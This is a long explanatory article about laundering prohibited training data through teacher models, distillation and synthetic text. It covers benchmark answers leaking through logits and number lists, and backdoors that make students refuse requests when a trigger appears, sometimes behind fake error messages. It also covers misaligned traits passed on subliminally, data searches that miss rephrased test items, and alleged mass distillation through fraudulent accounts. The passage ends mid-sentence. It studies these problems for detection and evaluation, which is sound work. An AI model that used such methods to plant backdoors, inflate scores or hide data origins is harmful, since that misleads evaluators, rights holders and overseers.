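# Laundering Prohibited Training Data Through Teacher Models and Synthetic Data

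## How a second model can carry forbidden data past a rule

In machine learning, data laundering means training a model on forbidden data indirectly, through another model's output. A developer who is not allowed to train on certain documents instead trains on text from a model that has already learned from them. The new model can pick up much of what it would have learned from the documents, even though they are not in its training files. Laundering can be deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, because people who train on another model's text often do not know what that model learned from.

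A law, a licence, a contract, an agreement between states or the rules of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) may prohibit training on certain data. Enforcers usually start by inspecting the training data. How much they can miss depends on how models learn, particularly from each other.

### Training and fine-tuning

A language model predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computation uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The model keeps no archive of the documents. Some passages survive word for word, but a document mostly leaves small changes across many predictions,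 and nobody can simply inspect the weights to tell which document caused them.

Developers first pre-train a model, which takes most of the computing power and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that publishes its models together with their training data, describes one such run in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and then on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones. Developers then fine-tune the base model, either by training it on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions, or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a person or a checking program scores well.

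Before pre-training, developers collect raw text and discard some of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, this curation can reduce copyright and privacy violations and remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In practice, then, developers tend to apply a prohibition on training data by deciding which files to keep.

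### Teachers and students

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why this works. Given a photo of a BMW, an image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between these wrong answers shows which things the classifier treats as similar. A student trained to match all the probabilities gets this information along with the right answer, so it can often learn from much less data. To give the small probabilities more influence on the student's training, the researchers divided the teacher's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution.

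A small experiment by Hinton and colleagues illustrates the central problem of data laundering. They trained a teacher model to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, then removed every 3 from the images they used to train the student. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After the researchers raised one number that sets how readily the student answers "3", it got 98.6 percent of them right. They chose the size of that increase using test performance, so the result is somewhat inflated. Still, the student had learned to recognise threes from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. Each 2 that the teacher rated as slightly similar to a 3 carried a little information about what a 3 looks like. The threes were not prohibited data, but if they had been, a search of the student's training images would have found no violation.

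For language models, researchers call this logit distillation, after the logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. If the teacher gives token k a probability q(k) of coming next, and the student gives it p(k), training minimises −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the vocabulary and every position in the text. Ordinary training uses the same formula with q set to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

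Storing a teacher's outputs takes a lot of disk space. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) ran an openly documented teacher model with 8 billion weights over 1.7 trillion tokens of text. The teacher produced about 131,000 logits for each token. The team kept only the 256 highest probabilities, roughly 2 kilobytes per token, and still needed about 1.5 petabytes after compression. The students' strengths and weaknesses were very similar to the teacher's.

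Sequence distillation trains the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes three steps for machine translation: train a teacher, run it over the training set to get its best-scoring translation of each sentence, and train the student on those translations as if people had written them. The chosen words carry less information than the probabilities of all the alternatives, but outsiders usually have nothing else. *SODA* (2026) points out that someone who distils a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude gets only its text, not its logits or internal values. This text matters for laundering because people can copy it, mix it with other data and publish it like any other dataset, without mentioning the teacher.

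### Why developers do this anyway

Most distillation is routine engineering. Panferov and colleagues produced three smaller models with less than 12 percent of the computation used to pre-train the teacher. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists benefits of authorised distillation including models that run on a user's own device, lower running costs and faster answers. By "authorised" it means distillation inside one company or under a permissive licence.

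Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced, helps make up for a supply of usable web text that is levelling off. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call it a standard component of training. They had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists and mathematics problems, then trained new models on an even mixture of rewritten and original text. Models trained with the mathematics format averaged 15.31 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.77 for the best ordinary web collection they tried. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which draws on more than a thousand trained models, puts the best share of rephrased text at around 30 percent. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training.

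So a blanket ban on training with model output would affect much of normal practice. The same research shows that laundering could take little compute. Niklaus and colleagues found that for most kinds of rewriting, a generator with about one billion weights did as well as much larger ones. This rewriting is meant to keep the information in a page while changing its form.

### What a rule may forbid

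Five kinds of data are often prohibited. Test questions are off limits because a model that has seen them can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Copyrighted works may be off limits by law or licence, and sometimes the problem is how the developer obtained them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, a US court found the training itself highly transformative, but the company still settled for about $1.5 billion over pirated books. Privacy law restricts the use of personal data. Developers may leave out dangerous scientific data, such as data on pathogens, so that the model cannot help anyone misuse it. Finally, the terms of most commercial language models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a developer therefore has as much reason to check the generator's licence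 as the licence of any human text the outputs replace.

These rules protect different things, so a paraphrase does not defeat them all equally. Copyright mainly protects a work's wording. A rule against training on pathogen data is meant to keep the information out of the model, so a good summary is as harmful as a copy.

### Two meanings of laundering

Sometimes the teacher has learned from forbidden data and passes on what it learned. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) used the term in this sense in *Data Laundering*. They trained a teacher on a benchmark's test questions, distilled it into a student with the help of unrelated questions, and compared the steps to the placement, layering and integration of dirty money. They also warned that researchers can do this unintentionally if they do not know what their teacher trained on. Critics of the AI industry make a similar complaint about creative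 work. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded a non-profit that certifies AI companies for respecting creators' rights, told Fast Company Middle East that synthetic data is a legitimate help but that its effect is partly "copyright laundering". In all these cases, the student's developer may have every right to use the text in the files, but the origin of its content is in doubt.

In other cases the teacher's outputs are themselves the forbidden data, whatever the teacher learned from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, against its terms of service. The post calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to its use without permission. Some of the alleged requests were for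 Claude to grade answers, and those grades could guide a student model's training even where the student wasn't trained on Claude's prose.

If the accusation is right, the companies' own training data contained the forbidden text, but this was not yet laundering in the strict sense. Laundering would begin if a company trained one model on those exchanges with Claude and then used that model as the teacher for the next. A paragraph from Claude carries no label that an outsider could recognise, so Anthropic relied on its own records, chiefly IP addresses and request metadata.

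The two situations call for different evidence. An investigator has to know what the teacher trained on to show that it passed on forbidden documents, but has to connect the student with the teacher to show that a developer used forbidden outputs. Both problems can arise with a single chatbot, for instance if it learned from pirated books and a rival then trained a model on its answers.

"Laundering" also has two related but distinct uses. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a developer rewriting proprietary texts and training on the rewritten versions, which lets the developer later deny having used the originals. If a model does the rewriting, it needs the forbidden text only in its prompt, so a clean training record for that model doesn't guarantee that its output is free of forbidden data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents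 a collection of openly licensed text, uses "license laundering" to mean reposting a copyrighted work under a licence that the poster had no right to give. The text stays the same, so a search can still find it.

### An invented case: the freezer manual

Suppose a publisher sells a service manual for commercial freezers under a licence that forbids training on it. One page describes a fault that no other publication mentions: if the compressor in a certain freezer cuts out twice within ninety seconds, the compressor is fine and the door gasket has swollen.

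Company A trains a model on the manual anyway. It then has the model write 200,000 short repair guides, question-and-answer sheets and exercises, and publishes them under an open licence. Company B, which has never seen the manual, fine-tunes its own model on the guides. When a café owner describes a freezer that keeps cutting out, Company B's model suggests checking the door gasket.

An inspector has three tools. The first is a search for runs of words that appear in both the manual and a training file. The second is a filter that removes anything that comes from the publisher's website or carries its copyright notice. The third is a simple data declaration, in which a developer lists the datasets it trained on.

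| Step | Search for copied text | Filter | Simple data declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual | Matches throughout | Blocks it | None exists yet |
| Company A's training files | Matches, if company A opens the files | Would have blocked the manual, had company A used it | Names the manual, or covers it with "technical literature" |
| The synthetic guides | At most a few stray matches, such as a part name | Lets them through: new text, new publisher, open licence | "Repair guides written by company A's model" |
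| Company B's training files | No match that points to the manual | Lets them through | "Open dataset of synthetic repair guides" |

The inspector could make each tool stricter, but stricter tools would also catch lawful material. A search for similar meaning would catch more than a search for identical wording, and there is room for improvement, since *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that standard cleaning methods remove few of the reworded test questions in training data. But any honest guide to freezers will resemble the manual in places. A filter for the whole subject would remove these guides, along with all the lawful material on freezer repair. Even that filter might not be enough. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found that students improved on a benchmark after training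 only on number sequences from a teacher that had trained on its questions.

Company B's declaration is harder to fault because everything in it is true, but it doesn't cover the teacher or the teacher's own data. Only a lineage declaration, which would cover both, could reveal the manual.

The publisher could test company B's model directly instead of examining the files. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar text they have not seen. Li and colleagues measured how rewriting the training text affects this kind of test, using a Llama 2 model they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. When the model had trained on the original articles, the simplest test distinguished them perfectly from unseen ones, with a score of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. When it had trained on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, the score fell to 0.539. Their paper also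 describes a way to recover part of the signal by guessing the style of the rewriting. For the freezer manual, the odd fact about the gasket might be better evidence than the wording, though a repair technician could have posted the same observation on a forum.

Company B's model can learn only the parts of the manual that company A's model learned and then wrote, more or less accurately, into the guides.

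*The Common Pile v0.1* notes that people have released datasets under open licences even though the text came from language models trained on unlicensed data. Its compilers avoided model-written text for that reason. Distillation can be done openly. The developers of Apertus and K2-Horizon publish what their models trained on, so an outsider can at least begin to trace where the data came from. *K2-Horizon* says that the pipelines that build training data are the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose.

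Any real case, deliberate or accidental, comes down to four questions:

1. **What did the rule forbid?** For the freezer manual it could be copying the wording, using the facts, or training on the document at all, and company B's position differs under each.
2. **What passed on to the student?** It may be one fact about a gasket, a general skill at diagnosing faults, or nothing that anyone can measure.
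3. **What trace remained?** It could lie in the student's files, in its behaviour, or in records of how the synthetic text came about.
4. **Who could see that trace?** The café owner and the publisher can only question company B's model. Company B can also search the guides. The file that contains the manual is on company A's disks.

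## Test answers passed on through unrelated training data

Benchmarks make it easy to measure what a teacher passes on, because the forbidden material is a fixed list of questions and the result is a score. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov et al., 2024) mainly uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25 percent. In the placement stage, a teacher trains on the GPQA questions and answers until it gets nearly all of them right. In the layering stage, a student learns to imitate the teacher's logits on a different, legitimate dataset, usually a collection of medical exam questions called MedMCQA. The student never sees a GPQA question during this training. In the integration stage, the student takes the GPQA test, and its score goes into a results table as if it had been obtained legitimately.

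During layering, training tries to make this number as small as possible:

L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard is the ordinary training penalty for giving the correct medical answer too little probability. L_soft measures how far the student's scores for the answer options are from the teacher's. The researchers tried two versions of L_soft, one using the average squared difference and the other using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight α ranges from 0, which trains the student only on the correct answers to the medical questions, to 1, which trains it only on the teacher's scores.

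A two-layer version of BERT, an early language model, scored 25.76 percent on GPQA after ordinary training on the medical questions, about what random guessing would score. After distillation from the contaminated teacher, it averaged 73.94 percent over three runs. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 50.6 percent, and OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, scored 77.3 percent.

The best evidence that the teacher was responsible comes from varying α while keeping the student and the 20,000 medical questions the same. With the squared-difference version, the score rose from 25.76 percent at α = 0 to 48.48 percent at α = 0.1 and 74.75 percent at α = 1.

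The topic of the medical questions mattered surprisingly little. The student still scored 48.99 percent when the researchers replaced every question and answer with random characters, and 28.65 percent when they replaced everything with the letter "a" repeated. They count the second score as above chance, but on 198 questions it could easily be luck.

Other models scored lower, so the 74 percent is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. A two-layer GPT-2 reached 43.01 percent and the full twelve-layer version 50.34 percent. Two students from Meta's Llama family, with 1 and 3 billion weights, scored 35.85 and 39.39 percent after learning from a teacher that had scored 100 percent. The paper doesn't give these Llama models' GPQA scores before distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of their performance came from the teacher.

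The researchers also repeated the distillation, using each student as the teacher for a fresh one. At α = 1, five successive BERT students scored 74.75, 73.23, 73.23, 70.71 and 72.22 percent. At α = 0.6, the scores fell from 70.71 to 54.04 percent, presumably because the correct medical answers diluted the teacher's influence a little more each time. The run at α = 1 is more troubling for anyone who has to check a model's origins. An inspector would find medical questions in the training data of the fifth student, its teacher and that teacher's teacher, and would have to go back five steps to find the GPQA questions.

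### Why logits can carry answers that nobody asked for

It seems odd that scores on medical questions, or even on random characters, can contain the answers to a science test. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied a version of the problem in which the student could not work out the answers for itself. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and randomly assigned each to one of 1,000 classes, so there was no rule to discover. A GPT-2 teacher memorised the list. Students then trained on the teacher's probabilities for part of the list and were tested on the rest.

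Students that saw 20 percent of the sequences classified 21.3 percent of the unseen ones correctly. This rose to 52.4 percent for students that saw half of the sequences and 65.2 percent for those that saw 80 percent. Guessing would be correct 0.1 percent of the time.

A much simpler teacher shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher has d weights, multiplies each of d input numbers by its weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by whether the sum z is positive or negative. A student that sees only the chosen class learns one bit per example. A student that sees z itself gets an equation:

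w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d = z

The inputs x are known, so the student can solve for all d unknown weights w once it has d independent equations. It then has an exact copy of the teacher, including everything the teacher memorised.

For this to leak anything, the teacher must be able to memorise more examples than the student needs. A large teacher of this kind can memorise up to about 2d random labels, while in theory the student needs only d examples. In one experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová, d was 1,600 and the student saw 80 percent of the teacher's examples, so in theory the full list had to contain 2,000. In practice, with a list of about 2,016, the student correctly labelled at least 99 percent of the examples it had never seen.

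In this simple case, the equations can come from any d independent inputs, not just examples the teacher memorised. This may partly explain why random characters worked for BERT. Real language models are not systems of linear equations, and the GPT-2 students never recovered the whole list. But their teacher's probabilities still depended on the weights that held the memorised answers.

The leak depends on how much of the teacher's probability distribution the student receives. The extra information disappears at a very low temperature, where almost all the probability goes to one answer, and at an extremely high one, where all answers become equally likely. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero also lowered the students' scores on unseen items. The researchers suspect that the common practice of storing only the highest probabilities may block some of this transfer, though they tested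 it only on small networks.

### Passing answers on through text alone

Someone who distils a commercial model usually gets its text but not its logits, so it matters whether test answers can pass through text alone. In the 2026 paper *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov and colleagues compared four channels. The teacher either answered 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, or continued 3,000 lists of random numbers, a method from earlier work on how models pass on traits. For each kind of output, one student trained on the text alone and another on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at every position of the same text.

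The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B, from Alibaba, and Gemma-4B, from Google. Each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B. To contaminate the teachers, the researchers trained them on 448 GPQA questions that included all 198 in the Diamond set. The teachers learned to produce only the letter of the correct answer. The researchers changed the order of the options between training and testing, so a teacher could not do well by memorizing the correct letter for each question.

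All four students improved on GPQA after training on text alone, even when the text consisted only of numbers. The average gain was 3.17 points with number lists and 4.81 points with Dolly answers. Access to the logits did not increase the average gain, which was 1.9 points with number lists and again 4.81 with Dolly answers. If these gains do reflect leaked answers, no filter based on the content of the training data could be expected to stop the leak.

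After training on number lists, the student, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 26.26 to 29.80 percent, which is only seven more correct answers out of 198 (from 52 to 59). The researchers also ran a control for this student with a clean teacher, the same Qwen3-1.7B without any training on GPQA. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| What Qwen3-0.6B trained on | Clean teacher | Teacher trained on GPQA | Difference |
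|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, text only | 56 | 59 | 3 |
| Number lists, with logits | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Dolly answers, text only | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| Dolly answers, with logits | 51 | 59 | 8 |

With number lists, four of the seven extra correct answers appeared even though the teacher had never trained on the test, leaving a difference of three. Someone who guesses on all 198 questions will get 49.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and two people guessing independently will differ by three or more about three times in four. The ten-question difference with Dolly text is better evidence, but independent guessers would differ by at least that much roughly one time in four. Two students that start from the same model probably agree more often than independent guessers, so this comparison somewhat overstates the role of luck. However, each result comes from a single training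 run.

The claim still has some support, since all four students improved after training on text, and Gemma-4B gained 13 questions from Dolly text. But Gemma had no clean-teacher control, and for Qwen3-0.6B on number lists, the control showed more than half of the gain. The GPQA results are compatible with leaked answers passing through text, but the gains are too small to establish it.

### Larger gains that are not leaked answers

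The results are much stronger for ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. After training on number lists as text, Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.31 percent with a teacher trained on ARC, against 47.44 percent with a clean teacher. On a test of 1,172 questions, the difference is about 104 questions, far more than luck would explain. With Dolly text, the difference was 8.02 points.

For ARC, however, the teacher had trained only on the 1,119 questions of the training set, which anyone may use, so it had no test answers to pass on to the student. Mansurov and colleagues make this distinction themselves and describe the ARC result as a transfer of task knowledge. If the training set had been off limits, transferring this knowledge would be laundering, but it would not show that a teacher can pass on a test's answers through a list of numbers.

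It is also unclear how much of this knowledge was about science. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 models and found that ARC scores depend heavily on how the test presents its questions. In the usual version, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Models trained after November 2023 did no better on this version than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones, apparently because they had become better at multiple choice.

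The contaminated teachers in the 2026 experiments practised answering multiple-choice questions, and their students took the test in the same format. The students may therefore have picked up some skill at choosing letters. Comparison with the clean teacher can't rule this out, because that teacher had neither the practice nor the test answers. A teacher trained on an unrelated multiple-choice test would be a better control.

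The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that they had little room for improvement. This is convincing for Gemma-4B, which started at 89.42 percent, slightly above its teacher's 88.57 percent. It is less convincing for Gemma-2B, which started at 77.82 percent, more than ten points below the teacher, and gained 0.17 points from number lists as text. Qwen3-1.7B started only four points lower than Gemma-2B and gained 3.07 points.

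One way to separate leaked answers from general skill is to contaminate the teacher with half of a benchmark and see whether the student improves more on that half. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* used such a split, but trained a model directly on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, without a contaminated teacher in between. The model's accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on both halves, so it was not simply recalling answers. Some of the improvement may have come from training on solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Still, the result shows why a higher GPQA score is not enough to prove that particular answers passed from teacher to student.

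### Backdoors pass through logits but hardly through text

A second set of experiments in the same 2026 paper gave a much clearer result. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior only when a certain trigger appears in a request. Mansurov and colleagues gave their teachers a backdoor by training them to refuse any request that contained the trigger. As triggers, they tried the made-up word "BadMagic", two random numbers, and a set of ordinary words ("name", "difference" and "many") scattered through the request. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of the requests that contained a trigger.

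Students that trained on text hardly picked this up at all. Over all triggers and both kinds of text, they refused 1.72 percent of requests containing a trigger, slightly less than the 2.19 percent of models that had not been through distillation. Students that trained on logits refused 20.47 percent. The effect was strongest with the ordinary-word trigger and Dolly answers:

| Student | Refusals after training on text | Refusals after training on logits |
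|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

None of these students had trained on an example of the backdoor. The researchers explain that a backdoor only shows when its trigger is present. Without the trigger, the teacher writes normal text, and a student that sees only this text has no evidence of the hidden rule. The logits also include the probabilities of words the teacher did not write, and these probabilities may have changed slightly when the teacher learned the backdoor.

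The students' refusals were also hard to recognise. The teachers had learned one fixed sentence, but no student reproduced it exactly, so searching for it would have found no refusals. The researchers found them by having another model classify the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 98 percent of a sample of 50. Some students made up an excuse. One declined to write a database query, claiming that "BadMagic" was not valid in the query language, which would look like an ordinary error message to an auditor.

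The backdoor results make the GPQA results harder to explain. Like a backdoor, a memorised answer shows up only when the teacher gets the right prompt. If hidden rules don't get through text because the text never shows them, individual test answers shouldn't either. Mansurov and colleagues argue that training on a benchmark changes a model more broadly than a backdoor does, and that these changes show up in all its text. That may be right, but a broad change sounds more like a general skill, such as handling multiple-choice questions, than like 198 separate answers.

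The 2026 results do not contradict the 2024 ones, because the experiments differed. In the main 2024 runs, the BERT student copied its teacher's scores for the answer options of 20,000 multiple-choice questions, which is nearly the same task as the test. The Qwen and Gemma students in 2026 copied word probabilities in general answers or lists of numbers, from teachers that had learned the test far less thoroughly. The Qwen teacher got only 56.57 percent on GPQA Diamond after training on every question in it. Together, the two papers are good evidence that specific test answers can pass through logits when the training task resembles the test, but the evidence that they can pass through text alone is still weak.

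### Why searching the training data misses it

Developers usually protect a benchmark by decontamination, which means deleting training data that matches the test questions. Most count overlapping text as a match. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted any shared run of 13 words as a match, and for GPT-4 any shared run of 50 characters.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how easily overlap detection fails. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 rewrite each test question, ran an overlap detector on the new version, and tried again if it was flagged. In one math problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", while the numbers and the solution stayed the same.

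They then trained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the rewritten questions. Its score on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, it rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent, about the level of GPT-4. When they compared detection methods, a search for shared ten-word sequences found none of the rewritten questions.

Yang and colleagues proposed a better search, in which software finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test question and GPT-4 judges whether any of them is the same question reworded. This caught nearly all the rewritten questions in their tests. It also found apparently unintended contamination. CodeAlpaca, a collection of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Some of these matches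 may be coincidental, since one asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which any beginner's course might include.

Three years later, most methods that developers disclose still search for matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reviews nine model releases and finds that only Gemini 2.5's mentions comparing meaning, without details. The researchers also searched the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, for examples that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP. None of the published cleaning methods they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the matches.

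A judge that compares meaning would do much better on such data, but it would not help against laundering through a teacher, because it needs a training example that resembles a test question. A student that trains on "507, 417, 267" has no such example, and the 2026 researchers made sure that no GPQA or ARC text appeared in any of the students' training data. Mansurov and colleagues did find 47 pairs of MedMCQA and GPQA questions with some similarity in meaning, but deleting these would not have solved the problem, as the results with random characters show.

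The remaining option is to look for an inflated score. Yang and colleagues recommend new questions that are used only once, since a student cannot inherit answers to questions written after its teacher was trained. Evaluators can also test the model on a second benchmark of the same skill to see whether it does equally well. These checks can show that a score overstates the model's ability, but not whether the cause is laundering, ordinary contamination or extensive practice with the format.

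Keeping the answers private would prevent deliberate laundering more directly, because nobody can train a teacher on an answer key they don't have. Mansurov and colleagues point out that outsiders could then no longer find mistakes in the test, as they did with the many errors in MMLU. For accidental cases, they suggest using only teachers whose training data is known. Test material can get into a commercial model without its developer doing anything unusual. They cite a review in which about 42 percent of the papers examined had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, often by testing the models on it. A developer who later used one of those models as a teacher could not check which test data it had retained.

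## Traits passed on through data that never mentions them

The number lists in the GPQA experiments came from earlier research showing that a student can pick up a teacher's habits, such as naming owls as its favourite animal, from training data unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described the effect and gave it its name, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in April 2026.

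In the basic experiment, the researchers create a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) saying that it loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that is not a plain list in the right format. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it in many wordings what its favourite animal is.

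With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, students trained on the teacher's number lists named its favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the Nature paper. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone does not explain the change. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems.

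In a more worrying version, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher they had fine-tuned on insecure code. This training can make a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and in the reasoning version they kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave harmful answers, while students of ordinary teachers did not. If a rule had forbidden training on the insecure code, training students on this teacher's outputs would be laundering.

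The researchers could not reliably find the traits in the data, either by reading many of the examples themselves or by using language models as classifiers.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the main experiment exactly, because the company no longer offers the GPT-4.x fine-tuning used in the experiment. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated it on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Qwen2.5-7B showed the effect clearly, Gemma showed a smaller effect and Ministral showed almost none. The results also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen students named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often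 than the control did.

The student's base model matters even more. Number lists from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, which Cloud and colleagues think is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved version of a model.

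### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that fits this pattern. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce an error) towards imitating the teacher's output, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the subject of the training data.

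The core of the argument is short if the error is a squared difference, as in the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. For a given input, let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. As long as d is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. One training step of size η then changes the student's weights by

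Δθ = η JᵀJ d

The product of this change with d shows whether it points towards the teacher:

d · Δθ = η |Jd|²

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, because a square cannot be negative. It moves the student towards the teacher whenever the two models' outputs differ on that input, even if the input is a list of random numbers. If the teacher reached its weights through one small step that made it better at some task, the student's step also makes the student better at that task, or at least no worse. When the two models start from different weights, most of the difference in their outputs comes from those starting weights, so training the student to remove that difference may not reproduce anything the teacher learned.

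Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, in a stricter version of Hinton's experiment with the missing threes. They gave the network extra outputs that played no part in the classification. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on meaningless images, without seeing any digits or the teacher's scores for them. Afterwards, it classified real digits much better than chance. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* traces this to the inner layers that all the outputs share, because matching the extra outputs pulls those layers towards the teacher's.

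The theorem covers only the first training step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that later steps will go in the same direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved far from the starting point may pass on a smaller share of what it learned. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect, so the student may move towards the teacher without changing any of its answers. Nor does the theorem strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher and student there have identical weights and differ only in their system prompts.

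When a developer distills a rival's model, using only data on harmless subjects does not prevent the rival model's traits from being passed on. Different starting weights probably do prevent it, though the theorem does not prove this.

### What carries the trait

An early explanation was that some words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of, say, "087". Later work found that traits still transferred without such linked numbers. Schrodi and colleagues looked at what they call divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer disappeared when they left these tokens out of the training signal. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) explain that several continuations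 are about equally plausible at these positions, so a slight bias can determine which one the teacher writes.

A rival's customer could hardly use this as a filter, because finding the divergence tokens requires comparing the teacher with a version that has a different trait. A customer normally gets text from only one version.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards some behaviour when added to its activations. The researchers measured the average shift that the "you love cats" prompt caused in the teacher's activations and treated it as a steering vector. After the student trained on the numbers the teacher generated, its activations had shifted in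 a similar direction.

When they then removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along its new direction, more than half of the acquired preference went away. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not make the model name those animals, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either. The account also explains why the teacher and student need a shared base, since another model represents the same concept by a different direction.

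Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher a preference by training a steering vector instead of writing a prompt. The preference then passed to the student in all four models they tried, including three where prompts had shown no clear effect. They could also use the number lists and the base model to recover a vector close to the original and get a description of the bias in words. A developer whose model shares a base with the teacher could try this on purchased data, but the method needs the base model as well as the data.

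Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed the change through training. For each number list r, they calculated how much more probable the teacher's special prompt made it:

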